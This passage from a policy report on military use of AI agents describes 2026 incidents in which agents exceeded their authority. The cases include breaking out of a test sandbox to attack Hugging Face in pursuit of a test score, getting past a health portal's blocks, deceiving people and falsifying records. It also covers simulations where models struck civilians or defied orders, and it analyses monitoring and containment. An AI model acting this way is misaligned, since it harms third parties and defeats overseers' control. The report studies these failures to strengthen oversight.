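Automatic marking could warn the officer before the answer appears. But software that looks for sensitive words would miss the table above, because it contains only ordinary words and numbers. A more cautious system would mark too many harmless answers, and Wallin notes that over-classification can keep information from allies who need it. Labels also work only if other software applies the rules attached to them. In early 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a fault had let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own sent and draft folders, despite rules meant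 to prevent it. The users could already open those emails, which limited the harm.

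## Agents that act outside their authority

Overreach happens when an agent pursues its goal through steps that nobody authorised. It can do harm even when the agent's data is right and nobody is attacking it. Suppose a base has a backlog of 200 requests for access to shared files, and an officer tells an agent to clear it by Friday. The agent is authorised to decide 170 routine requests itself. The other 30 concern files from personnel investigations, and only the official responsible for those files may decide them. If the agent approves all 200 to clear the backlog, it has overreached on those 30.

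In a case of overreach, the agent makes a decision it has no authority to make. Nobody has tricked it, it may have read every form correctly, and all 30 people might even deserve the access. If the agent had instead misread a name and given a routine folder to the wrong captain, that would be a plain error, because it had the authority to make that decision. If an applicant had hidden a sentence in the form telling AI systems to approve it, that would be manipulation.

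Ordinary performance figures can therefore make overreach look like success. The officer's dashboard would show 100% of the backlog cleared, compared with 85% for an agent that stayed within its authority.

Authority is what people have decided an agent may do, and permission is what the software lets its account do. Either the agent's account had permission to approve the 30 requests, or the agent found a way around a block. If an account has too much permission, an office can fix that by changing a setting. An agent that gets around blocks, as several did in 2026, is harder to stop.

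### A gym and a health portal

In one of the mildest cases, an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user got the classes, but the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

The agent that entered an Australian government health site also had an ordinary task, researching medical spending. OpenAI was using it internally in June 2026, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents released in November. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then went to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, got past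 the portal's blocks and retrieved public and non-public files.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

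The slow discovery is more worrying than the stolen statistics. OpenAI's security team searched billions of old agent runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before emailing the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the email a day and a half later and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the breach.

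At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without that email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which agents took unintended actions. In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including calls for a new AI regulator and mandatory incident reports, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

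### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack software. The test used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got online, left messages for one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also got into an application on another company's cloud service, and later into part of OpenAI's own research network.

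OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The 1,200 sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

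The agents were trying to pass their test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they inferred from a published paper that the scoring program would also check how they had found those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the agents' methods, so the attack did not improve their scores.

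Some agents noted in their written reasoning that they were exceeding their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but said it served the goal. Another stopped over a similar concern until a different agent posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline. It treated this message as authorisation, although the sender had no power to give it, which should worry any organisation that relies on orders. Other agents refused to take part.

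Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An office can easily create the same conditions. For example, the officer's agent cannot properly clear all 200 requests by Friday if the official responsible for 30 of them is on leave.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related incident in early July did not understand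 what this meant.

OpenAI then quarantined the model most responsible and paused some training. It now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and they did not examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents because there were so many records, and they describe these agents as often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. The report is still better evidence than OpenAI's account alone, because they read original records that no other outsider had seen and took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's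 models.

### Tests by Anthropic and the British government

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) explains that the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but an outside supplier's test environment had a live internet connection. A harmful software package from one model ran on 15 systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

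Whether this was overreach depends on the information the models had. If a model attacks a real company because its instructions describe the company as a practice target, the people who set up the test made the mistake. A model overreaches if it finds clear signs that the target is real and continues the attack. Siddik treats both companies' accounts as preliminary and warns against merging them, because the test environments and the routes out of them differed.

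In its July tests, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, according to a post by OpenAI. The filters that normally block hacking were off. The Institute documented 19 actions meant to compromise real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The agents were authorised to use the internet, but not to deceive people.

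The Institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn the users the agents had contacted. Its researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so there were fewer than 19 independent failures.

In September OpenAI shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A developer can therefore catch the problem before release, but OpenAI had not solved it by September. "Not reliably" could mean that the model failed on one task in ten or one in ten thousand, and an office considering it would need to know which.

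### Do the incidents apply to armed forces?

These cases are good evidence about a military agent only if that agent has a similar model, task, level of access and safeguards. The table gives the closest military equivalent of each case.

| Incident | Assigned task | Conditions | Closest military equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attack test software | Reduced safeguards; agents escaped isolation | Offensive cyber agent |
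| Anthropic's three cases | Hacking exercise | Test wrongly connected to the internet | Cyber agent in a faulty sandbox |
| UK tests | Attack a practice network | Internet on deliberately; filters off | Agentic red team |
| Medicare portal | Research medical spending | Internal agent without the usual safeguards | Staff research agent with web access |
| Gym | Book classes | Everyday use | Agent that books travel or clears requests |

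The best reason for caution in applying this evidence is that safeguards can change how models behave. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, stressed that the Hugging Face test did not reflect normal deployment. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI measured this itself, on one kind of task.

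Even a 100-fold reduction can leave a problem for a busy office. If an agent overreached in one task out of ten without safeguards, it would do so in one out of 1,000 with them. An office that gave it 20 tasks a day would see it overreach about once every 50 working days. These rates are invented, and an agent doing office work may overreach far less often than one told to break into software.

Some of GenAI.mil's models come from the developer whose agents attacked Hugging Face, though the Pentagon sets its own limits on them. Army Cyber Command's agents don't use commercial frontier models, and a less capable model is less likely to find a new way through a security barrier. Such a model could still approve the 30 restricted requests if its account had permission to do so.

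Most GenAI.mil agents probably only draft documents, so they lack the access needed to cause the worst outcomes. An agent that can't send a message or change a record can exceed its authority only in what it writes, for instance by promising a contractor an extension in a draft letter. The risk grows when staff connect the same agent to email or a records system. In the Medicare case, an agent given an ordinary research question and web access broke into a government site, although that agent lacked the safeguards a staff tool should have.

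Military cyber agents resemble the agents in these incidents much more closely. They work on live networks, and some are built to attack. The Army project page called for "minimal human oversight" of an offensive agent, and an agent with so little oversight could far exceed its authority before anyone noticed. The consequences could also be worse. Hugging Face did not know for at least five days who had attacked it. If a military agent strayed into another country's network, that government might treat the intrusion as deliberate and respond before anyone could explain it.

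### Checking that no agent has strayed

Army Cyber Command says none of its agents "have strayed". Lawrence reported that the command's head, Lieutenant General Eubank, credited a "tight framework" of limits. People also check the agents' work, so the claim may well be true, but it depends on what counts as straying and on whether anyone would have noticed.

Suppose an agent tries a forbidden step 50 times and the software blocks it every time. Eubank could accurately say that the agent had not strayed outside its limits. But the command plans to loosen those limits as agents improve, and the blocked attempts would be a strong warning against doing so.

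Organisations can also fail to notice when agents act outside their authority. If agents had done so three times and staff had a 30% chance of noticing each case, the chance that they missed all three would be 0.7³, or about 34%. OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach, even though it has far more records and specialists than most organisations.

According to The Decoder, METR says independent investigators of an incident should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A cleared team from outside the command could use much the same access to test Eubank's claim. The team would also need separate counts of the tasks completed in the sandbox and on the live network.

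The team should compare the agents' records with the network's own logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The team could also plant known violations among the records and count how many the command's reviewers catch. If the reviewers caught 19 out of 20 but reported no other violations, that would be much stronger evidence that the agents had stayed within their authority than if they had caught only six.

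The detailed records would have to stay secret, because they show how the Army defends its networks. But the command could probably publish the number of tasks, the number of blocked attempts and how many planted violations the reviewers caught without helping an attacker much.

### Limiting the damage

In May 2026, cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and to avoid giving agents broad or unrestricted access, as TechInformed reported. The US National Security Agency encouraged defence organisations to adopt the guidance's protections.

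For the backlog of access requests, the simplest protection is to give the agent an account that can approve the 170 routine requests but can only forward the other 30. Forwarding a request should count as completing it. If the officer's dashboard counts only approvals, the agent has an impossible task, and staff have a reason to widen its permissions. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is impossible, but an office should not have to rely on that training.

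Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake. For example, the agent could grant access that starts the next morning, so that the responsible official can cancel it overnight. If the official cancelled it a week later, the reader would lose access to the file but would already know what was in it. The gym's waiting list shows that an agent may be unable to undo even a small change it has made. An office should therefore test the undo function before relying on it.

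Logs help staff find out what happened and which other decisions to check. For each approval, the log should record the request, the rule that allowed it and the account that made it. Software outside the agent's control should write the log and store it where the agent cannot change it. An agent's own summary is a poor substitute because it may leave out the step that an investigator needs.

Staff also need a way to stop the agent, and someone on duty with the authority to use it. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent that approved a request every ten seconds could make 180 approvals in that time. A limit of 20 approvals an hour would reduce this to about ten. Staff should stop the agent by disabling its account, because the model may not follow a typed order to stop.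 If several agents share the work, staff may have to disable all of them.

These limits slow work down, and some don't suit every task. Waiting until morning is harmless for a file request but too slow for blocking a network attack. In network defence, stopping an agent suddenly can also leave an attack unanswered, so the command needs people or simpler software ready to take over.

Security barriers can also fail, as they did at OpenAI. Researchers expect that better barriers alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigation files would therefore be safest on a system with no connection to the agent, even if someone then had to handle those 30 requests by hand.

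## Human review, from staff papers to the use of force

Most of the safeguards against invented answers, hostile documents and agents that stray from their task end with a person approving the result. A system can record who approved it and when, but not whether that person could have told a good result from a bad one.

### When approval amounts to control

An approver controls an output if a serious error in it would probably lead them to change or reject it. Suppose a model condenses 60 pages of reports into two, and a major must approve the summary before it goes to a general.

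She needs enough time to read the reports behind each summary. At two minutes a page, that takes two hours, so if ten summaries reach her in an eight-hour day, she can check at most four in full. She needs knowledge of the subject, because a summary that confuses two types of vehicle will look fine to someone who can't tell them apart. She needs access to the reports, because without them she can judge only whether a summary is plausible, and models are very good at writing plausible text. She also has to be free to reject a summary. If the general wants it in ten minutes and her own rating depends on speed, she may approve a draft she doubts.

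A reviewer needs expertise, time and access to the sources, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. An expert with two free hours but no access to the reports behind a summary will still miss a warning that the summary left out. If she has the reports, she can check each sentence of the summary against them to catch unsupported statements, but to find omissions she has to start from the reports and check whether the summary includes what matters.

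### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to report. Approving a wrong figure because the software produced it is an error of commission, while overlooking a threat because no alert appeared is an error of omission. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

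Both tendencies can lead to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents in which three people died. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that the operators' established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result.

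Kahn and her colleagues also ran what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at images of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds per image. After answering, they usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

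When the AI's advice on the easier images was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%. These figures are adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice images right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjustment may not remove the whole effect of such a large difference.

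The experiment also made people commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, a step that office review usually skips. The major sees the summary first, so everything she then reads in the reports may seem to confirm it. For one summary in ten, she could instead read the reports and write down the main points before opening the summary. This would take some of the time the tool saved, but give her a fair estimate of how often the summaries leave something out.

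Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. This is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Calling a tool reliable in a launch announcement without giving measurements could therefore mislead the people who pay attention to evidence of testing.

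The results on algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted people as rejecting correct advice if they did not switch to it, and reported rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. They say they analysed only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their total of 516 cadet trials is close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The count therefore seems to include cadets who were right the first time and had nothing to change. If so, true aversion was much rarer than reported.

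Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little were the most likely to over-rely on it. Over-reliance levelled off among those with the most background. A short introductory course could therefore move some staff from distrust to overconfidence.

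People can also become careless when a tool performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. For example, a major who has approved 200 good summaries in a row may see little reason to open the reports behind the next one.

Neither aircraft experiment involved a language model. A cadet could compare an image with a guide in seconds, but checking a summary takes much longer. The experiments also measured only errors of commission, whereas a missing warning is an error of omission. The major's rate of missed errors could easily be higher than the cadets' 8%.

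### What gets past the reviewer

Suppose a headquarters produces 1,000 drafts and 50 of them contain a serious error. The number that gets through is

errors released = errors in the drafts × (1 − share caught)

The reviewer can matter as much as the model. In an invented example with 50 errors, a reviewer who catches 70% of them misses 15, while one who catches 40% misses 30.

A better model can also lead to worse results. Suppose a new model reduces the number of bad drafts from 50 to 30, but the reviewer, impressed, checks less carefully and catches 40% of them instead of 70%. The headquarters now releases 18 bad drafts instead of 15. At that catch rate, the new model would have to halve the original number of bad drafts, to 25, to bring releases back to 15.

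Producing more papers has a similar effect. If drafting becomes so easy that the headquarters writes 3,000 papers instead of 1,000, a reviewer who still catches 70% of errors lets 45 through. Catching 70% would be difficult with a third of the time for each paper.

A second reviewer helps most if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If the second also catches 70% of errors, independently of the first, only four or five of the 15 remaining errors get through. But suppose ten of those 15 are omissions that can be found only by checking the source documents, and neither reviewer opens them. The second reviewer then catches only three or four of the other five, and 11 or 12 errors remain.

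An office with 100 hours to review 1,000 drafts could spend six minutes on each, or an hour on each of the 100 that matter most. The second option seems better if the office knows which 100 those are, but it may not, because a routine summary can become important long after its author has finished with it.

### A summary becomes a target

In this invented case, a staff officer asks a model to summarise a week of reports about a town. One report says that military trucks parked outside a warehouse on 3 May. It adds that a resident said an aid agency had stored food there since April, but that nobody has confirmed this.

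| Document | What it says | What its reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Staff summary | "Military trucks use the warehouse." | Length, format and spelling |
| Intelligence assessment | "The warehouse is probably a supply depot." | Whether the summary supports this |
| Plan | "Disrupt enemy supply depots", with the warehouse on the list | Whether the list fits the commander's aim |
| Target recommendation | "Strike supply depot 14." | Coordinates, choice of weapon and the no-strike list |

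Each document follows fairly reasonably from the one before. The errors come at the start, when the staff officer only wants a shorter document, but the model describes one sighting as a habit and leaves out any mention of the aid agency. The approving commander has three earlier documents that agree with one another, and may not realise that all three depend on one sentence.

The commander may then approve an attack on a food store. International humanitarian law requires forces to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, but the commander never received the information that might have raised the question of whether the store was a civilian object. This can happen without an autonomous weapon of the kind that DoD Directive 3000.09 covers, because people wrote the plan, approved the strike and fired the weapon.

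Adding approvals does little if nobody looks at the original report. If each of the three later reviewers had an independent 40% chance of noticing the mistake, it would go unnoticed about 22% of the time (0.6³). If each saw only the previous document and had a 5% chance of noticing it, it would go unnoticed about 86% of the time (0.95³).

A human summarising the reports could also have dropped the caveat, but an analyst who had read them might remember the aid agency when the warehouse appeared on a target list. If a model wrote the summary, perhaps nobody in the headquarters read the line about the agency. The best remedy is to attach the original passage to each claim and carry it through all four documents. The recommendation would then show "one sighting; one unconfirmed report of civilian use" instead of three documents in agreement.

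### Language models in Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with computer vision. Palantir's Maven Smart System now brings satellite images, intercepted communications and other data together on one screen, where staff can approve targets and pass them to the units that will strike them. Accounts of "AI targeting" often don't distinguish computer vision from language models, though the two make different mistakes. For example, computer vision may mistake a bus for a missile launcher, while a language model may misreport what a witness said.

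The gain in speed is well documented. With Maven, about 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book about Maven, reported a senior targeting officer's estimate that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes, which leaves the final approver little time to find a mistake made earlier. Other people may already have spent hours on the target, so the total human thought behind a strike may be much more than 45 seconds.

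Evidence about language models in Maven came later. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) reviewed US contracts and could only infer that Maven used them, but found explicit evidence that Thunderforge did. Thunderforge, a system from Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft operations plans and test them in simulated wargames for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

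In 2026 The Washington Post reported that Maven, then running Anthropic's Claude, had suggested, located and prioritised targets in the war with Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later said that a Grok model used through Maven had helped forces deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The two accounts name different models, but Maven can run several, so they may both be right. Manson reported that computer vision had raised the number of targets staff could process in a day, though not necessarily strike, from under 100 to about 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000.

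These accounts don't show what a language model contributed to any strike. It may have searched a file, summarised a report or ranked a list. A wrong ranking is easier to notice than a caveat missing from a summary. In March 2026 The New York Times reported that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault for a strike on a school in Iran. Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon what role AI had played. Their question is reasonable, but it is not evidence that a model contributed to the mistake.

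### What happens when models play at war

Researchers can't observe a classified headquarters, so they have run simulations in which models govern fictional countries. The best-known early experiment is by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model ran all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with three opening situations.

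All five models escalated at first, even when the opening scenario contained no conflict. They rarely took violent or nuclear actions, but some did occur. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings, which no office would normally use as an assistant. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

In a 2025 experiment, Xu and colleagues (not the team that tested database questions) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models. Some models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise the experiment as finding that stronger reasoning did not reduce these risks. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs*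 (2025) reports that stronger reasoning often increased them. Either way, a military buyer can't assume that a model that reasons better will also be more restrained.

**Choosing targets.** Drinkall adapted the design of Rivera and colleagues to test targeting. Six countries in an air conflict could each take three actions a turn for 14 turns. Fifteen of the 30 available actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use sites such as power stations, and civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp. He ran each of three models 30 times.

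| Who chose the actions | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 |
| Pure chance, for comparison | Almost 100% | 42 |

The last row assumes that every country used all three actions and picked them at random, which makes 252 actions per simulation (6 × 14 × 3). Civilian strikes were one in six of the listed actions, so chance would produce 42. The models chose civilian strikes far less often, and even Llama's 3.47 were about 1.4% of 252 actions. But a commander would not accept an adviser who proposes bombing a hospital even once, so the share of simulations with any civilian strike is more useful. The average expected civilian deaths per dual-use or civilian strike also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

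Drinkall acknowledges several limits. Offering the models so many strikes may have encouraged them to choose strikes, the casualty values are rough estimates from a few past events, and there were no human players for comparison. The simulation also labelled every target correctly, so a model could score perfectly and still cause the strike in the warehouse case. There, the model would never have had to choose between a depot and a food store, because its own summary had removed the difference.

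**Reducing escalation.** In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could make a model escalate less. They repeated the neutral version of the 2024 game with a small model, Mistral 7B, and tested two changes. One lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token, and the other added a few dozen words to the prompt. They ran each variant ten times.

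| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries took about six nuclear actions across the ten simulations of the unchanged game, and none with the de-escalation prompt. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

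Their results support the narrower conclusion that escalation in these games depends heavily on settings, so a high score is not a fixed property of a model. But if a few dozen words can cut a score by more than half, the advice a commander receives may depend on how a staff officer phrased the request, and the commander may never see the phrasing. Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, but that doesn't help if its most likely answer is bad. The scoring also ignored whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that surrendered at once would have received a very low escalation score. Scores still rose over the 14 days in every version tracked day by day.

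The most recent results come from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a set of expert-written scenarios given to eight leading models. The models almost never used nuclear weapons but threatened to use them far more often. Their answers often changed from one run to the next, and the most escalatory models were among the least consistent. The country a model represented affected its answers more than sentences urging it to launch a nuclear strike did. A model's behaviour in a crisis often did not predict its behaviour on arms control.

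This is more reassuring than the 2024 experiment, though the tests differ too much to measure progress. It also shows the risk of asking a model for options only once and treating the reply as its settled answer. Asking ten times would show how much the answer varies. If seven replies recommend a threat and three recommend talks, the officer should probably not tell the commander that "the AI" recommends a threat.

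All these games gave the models authority over nuclear weapons, which no military is known to have done. The games are useful for comparing models under equal conditions and for finding behaviour to investigate before deployment. They don't measure how often a real headquarters would escalate, because no staff officers were there to question the advice, add secret information or ignore it. A better test would give teams of officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, vary the quality of that advice, and compare their decisions.

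### Do agents take over human judgement?

The January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that some of these agents would make human approval almost meaningless.

Her main concern is data fusion, in which software combines images, intercepts and reports into a single picture. In one of her examples, a commander says that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. An agent could search all the camera feeds and notice a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. It could also send a sensor for another look before answering. Davidovic acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Lattice, the Anduril fusion system she discusses, has a language-model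 agent at its centre. The argument is therefore mostly about systems that militaries plan to build. It has three premises:

1. Such an agent takes over initiative (what to look for, when to stop and when to ask a person) and interpretation (what the orders and reports mean).
2. Those choices largely explain why forces strike one target instead of another.
3. Human control requires a person's judgement to be a real part of that explanation.

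If all three are true, an officer who approves a strike on evidence selected by an agent is not exercising the judgement that international proposals on military AI call for. Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor who signs charges against an innocent person because the police left the alibi out of the file.

The first premise is true of an agent with wide freedom, but designers can limit that freedom. Davidovic objects that even if programmers write rules about when to consult a person, a language model will have to interpret them. This is true of rules written as instructions to the model, but not of ordinary software that blocks a target from being forwarded until an analyst has opened the original image. Davidovic also recommends some safeguards that no language model interprets, so her argument is partly a case for building agents differently.

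Human analysts also decide what to look for and what to leave out, and they make mistakes. The 2,000 people in the older targeting cell filtered nearly everything their commanders saw. This weakens the idea that commanders used to judge the evidence for themselves. It doesn't fully answer Davidovic, because a commander could ask an analyst what he had left out, and a careless analyst could lose his job or face an investigation. A model will also answer that question, but its answer may not describe how it reached its result.

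The warehouse case supports the second premise, since the missing line about the aid agency explains the strike better than the final signature does. But other human decisions also matter. Israel used a system called Lavender to search for suspected fighters in Gaza. Early reports said operators had only seconds to judge each suggestion. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, consider this probably wrong and say the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. A commander who accepts 70% confidence instead of 95% has made a choice that could explain many deaths, whether a person or a machine sorted the data. So agents can displace human judgement about a particular target while leaving people fully responsible for the policy.

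The importance of the third premise depends on why we want human judgement. Davidovic lists four purposes: safety, responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions. The reply that humans also make mistakes mainly concerns safety. If an agent misidentified fewer warehouses than analysts do, using it could save lives even if nobody's judgement explained each result. The crew of the Vincennes would have done better to accept the machine's identification, while the Patriot accidents are evidence against relying on the machine. To know whether people or software make fewer mistakes, we would need error rates for both on the same task, but the accounts of the Iran campaign give speeds and totals instead. Even a very low error rate would leave open who is responsible when someone is killed by mistake.

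Supporters of these tools also argue that faster analysis can reduce civilian harm, and it could. Software might find a recent photograph of children outside a building, or the one report that mentions an aid agency, in a pile that no analyst had time to read. But the result depends on how commanders use the time saved. Suppose forces strike 100 targets a day and four of those strikes are mistakes. If better analysis halves the error rate, they will make two mistakes a day at the same pace, but 20 if they use the extra speed to strike 1,000 targets. A faster campaign might save lives by ending the war sooner, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

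Davidovic thinks a ban on these agents is unrealistic. She recommends better testing, a limit on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and less reliance on nominal approval, which she calls "window dressing". She also argues that people can't supervise such agents in real time without help from other AI tools. She is probably right about supervising every step an agent takes, but an officer can open the original reports on one warehouse and look for a reason not to strike it without following every step.

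Staffing this would be possible. At 15 minutes for each of 1,000 targets a day, checking would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. A second, independent check would raise the total to about 63 people, still a small fraction of the 2,000 who once did the work without Maven.

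## Who tests, authorises and answers for these systems

An official had to approve the software for the headquarters network before anyone could ask a model to summarise the reports about the warehouse. That approval settles only one of four questions about the tool.

| Question | US instrument | A good answer for the summary tool |
|---|---|---|
| Is it secure enough to connect? | Authority to operate | It encrypts the reports and keeps out people without accounts |
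| Does it work for this task? | Testing and evaluation | Testers find few serious omissions in its summaries |
| May staff use it for this purpose? | Law, the AI ethical principles and, for weapons, Directive 3000.09 | The rules allow its use on intelligence reports |
| Who answers for harm? | Command responsibility and military discipline | A named commander knew the error rate and accepted it |

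### Approval, testing, permission and blame

A senior authorising official grants an authority to operate after reviewing the security evidence and accepting the remaining risk for the organisation. GenAI.mil's IL5 authorisation covers sensitive data in the cloud, and a unit that builds its own system there normally needs an authority to operate as well. Neither review covers whether a summary will keep an important detail, such as a line about an aid agency.

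Developmental tests check whether a system meets its specification, while operational tests have ordinary users do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. Only an operational test is likely to reveal that hurried staff approve summaries without opening the reports. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983, oversees such tests for major programmes. In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people. A tool for drafting awards that a clerk builds in Agent Designer is far too small for the office to oversee, so probably only the clerk's own unit will test it.

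Whether staff may use a tool for a given purpose depends first on ordinary law, such as privacy statutes and the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles of February 2020, which apply to office assistants as well as weapons, add that people must remain responsible for AI and that systems must be equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means staff can understand and audit how a system works, and "governable" means they can notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

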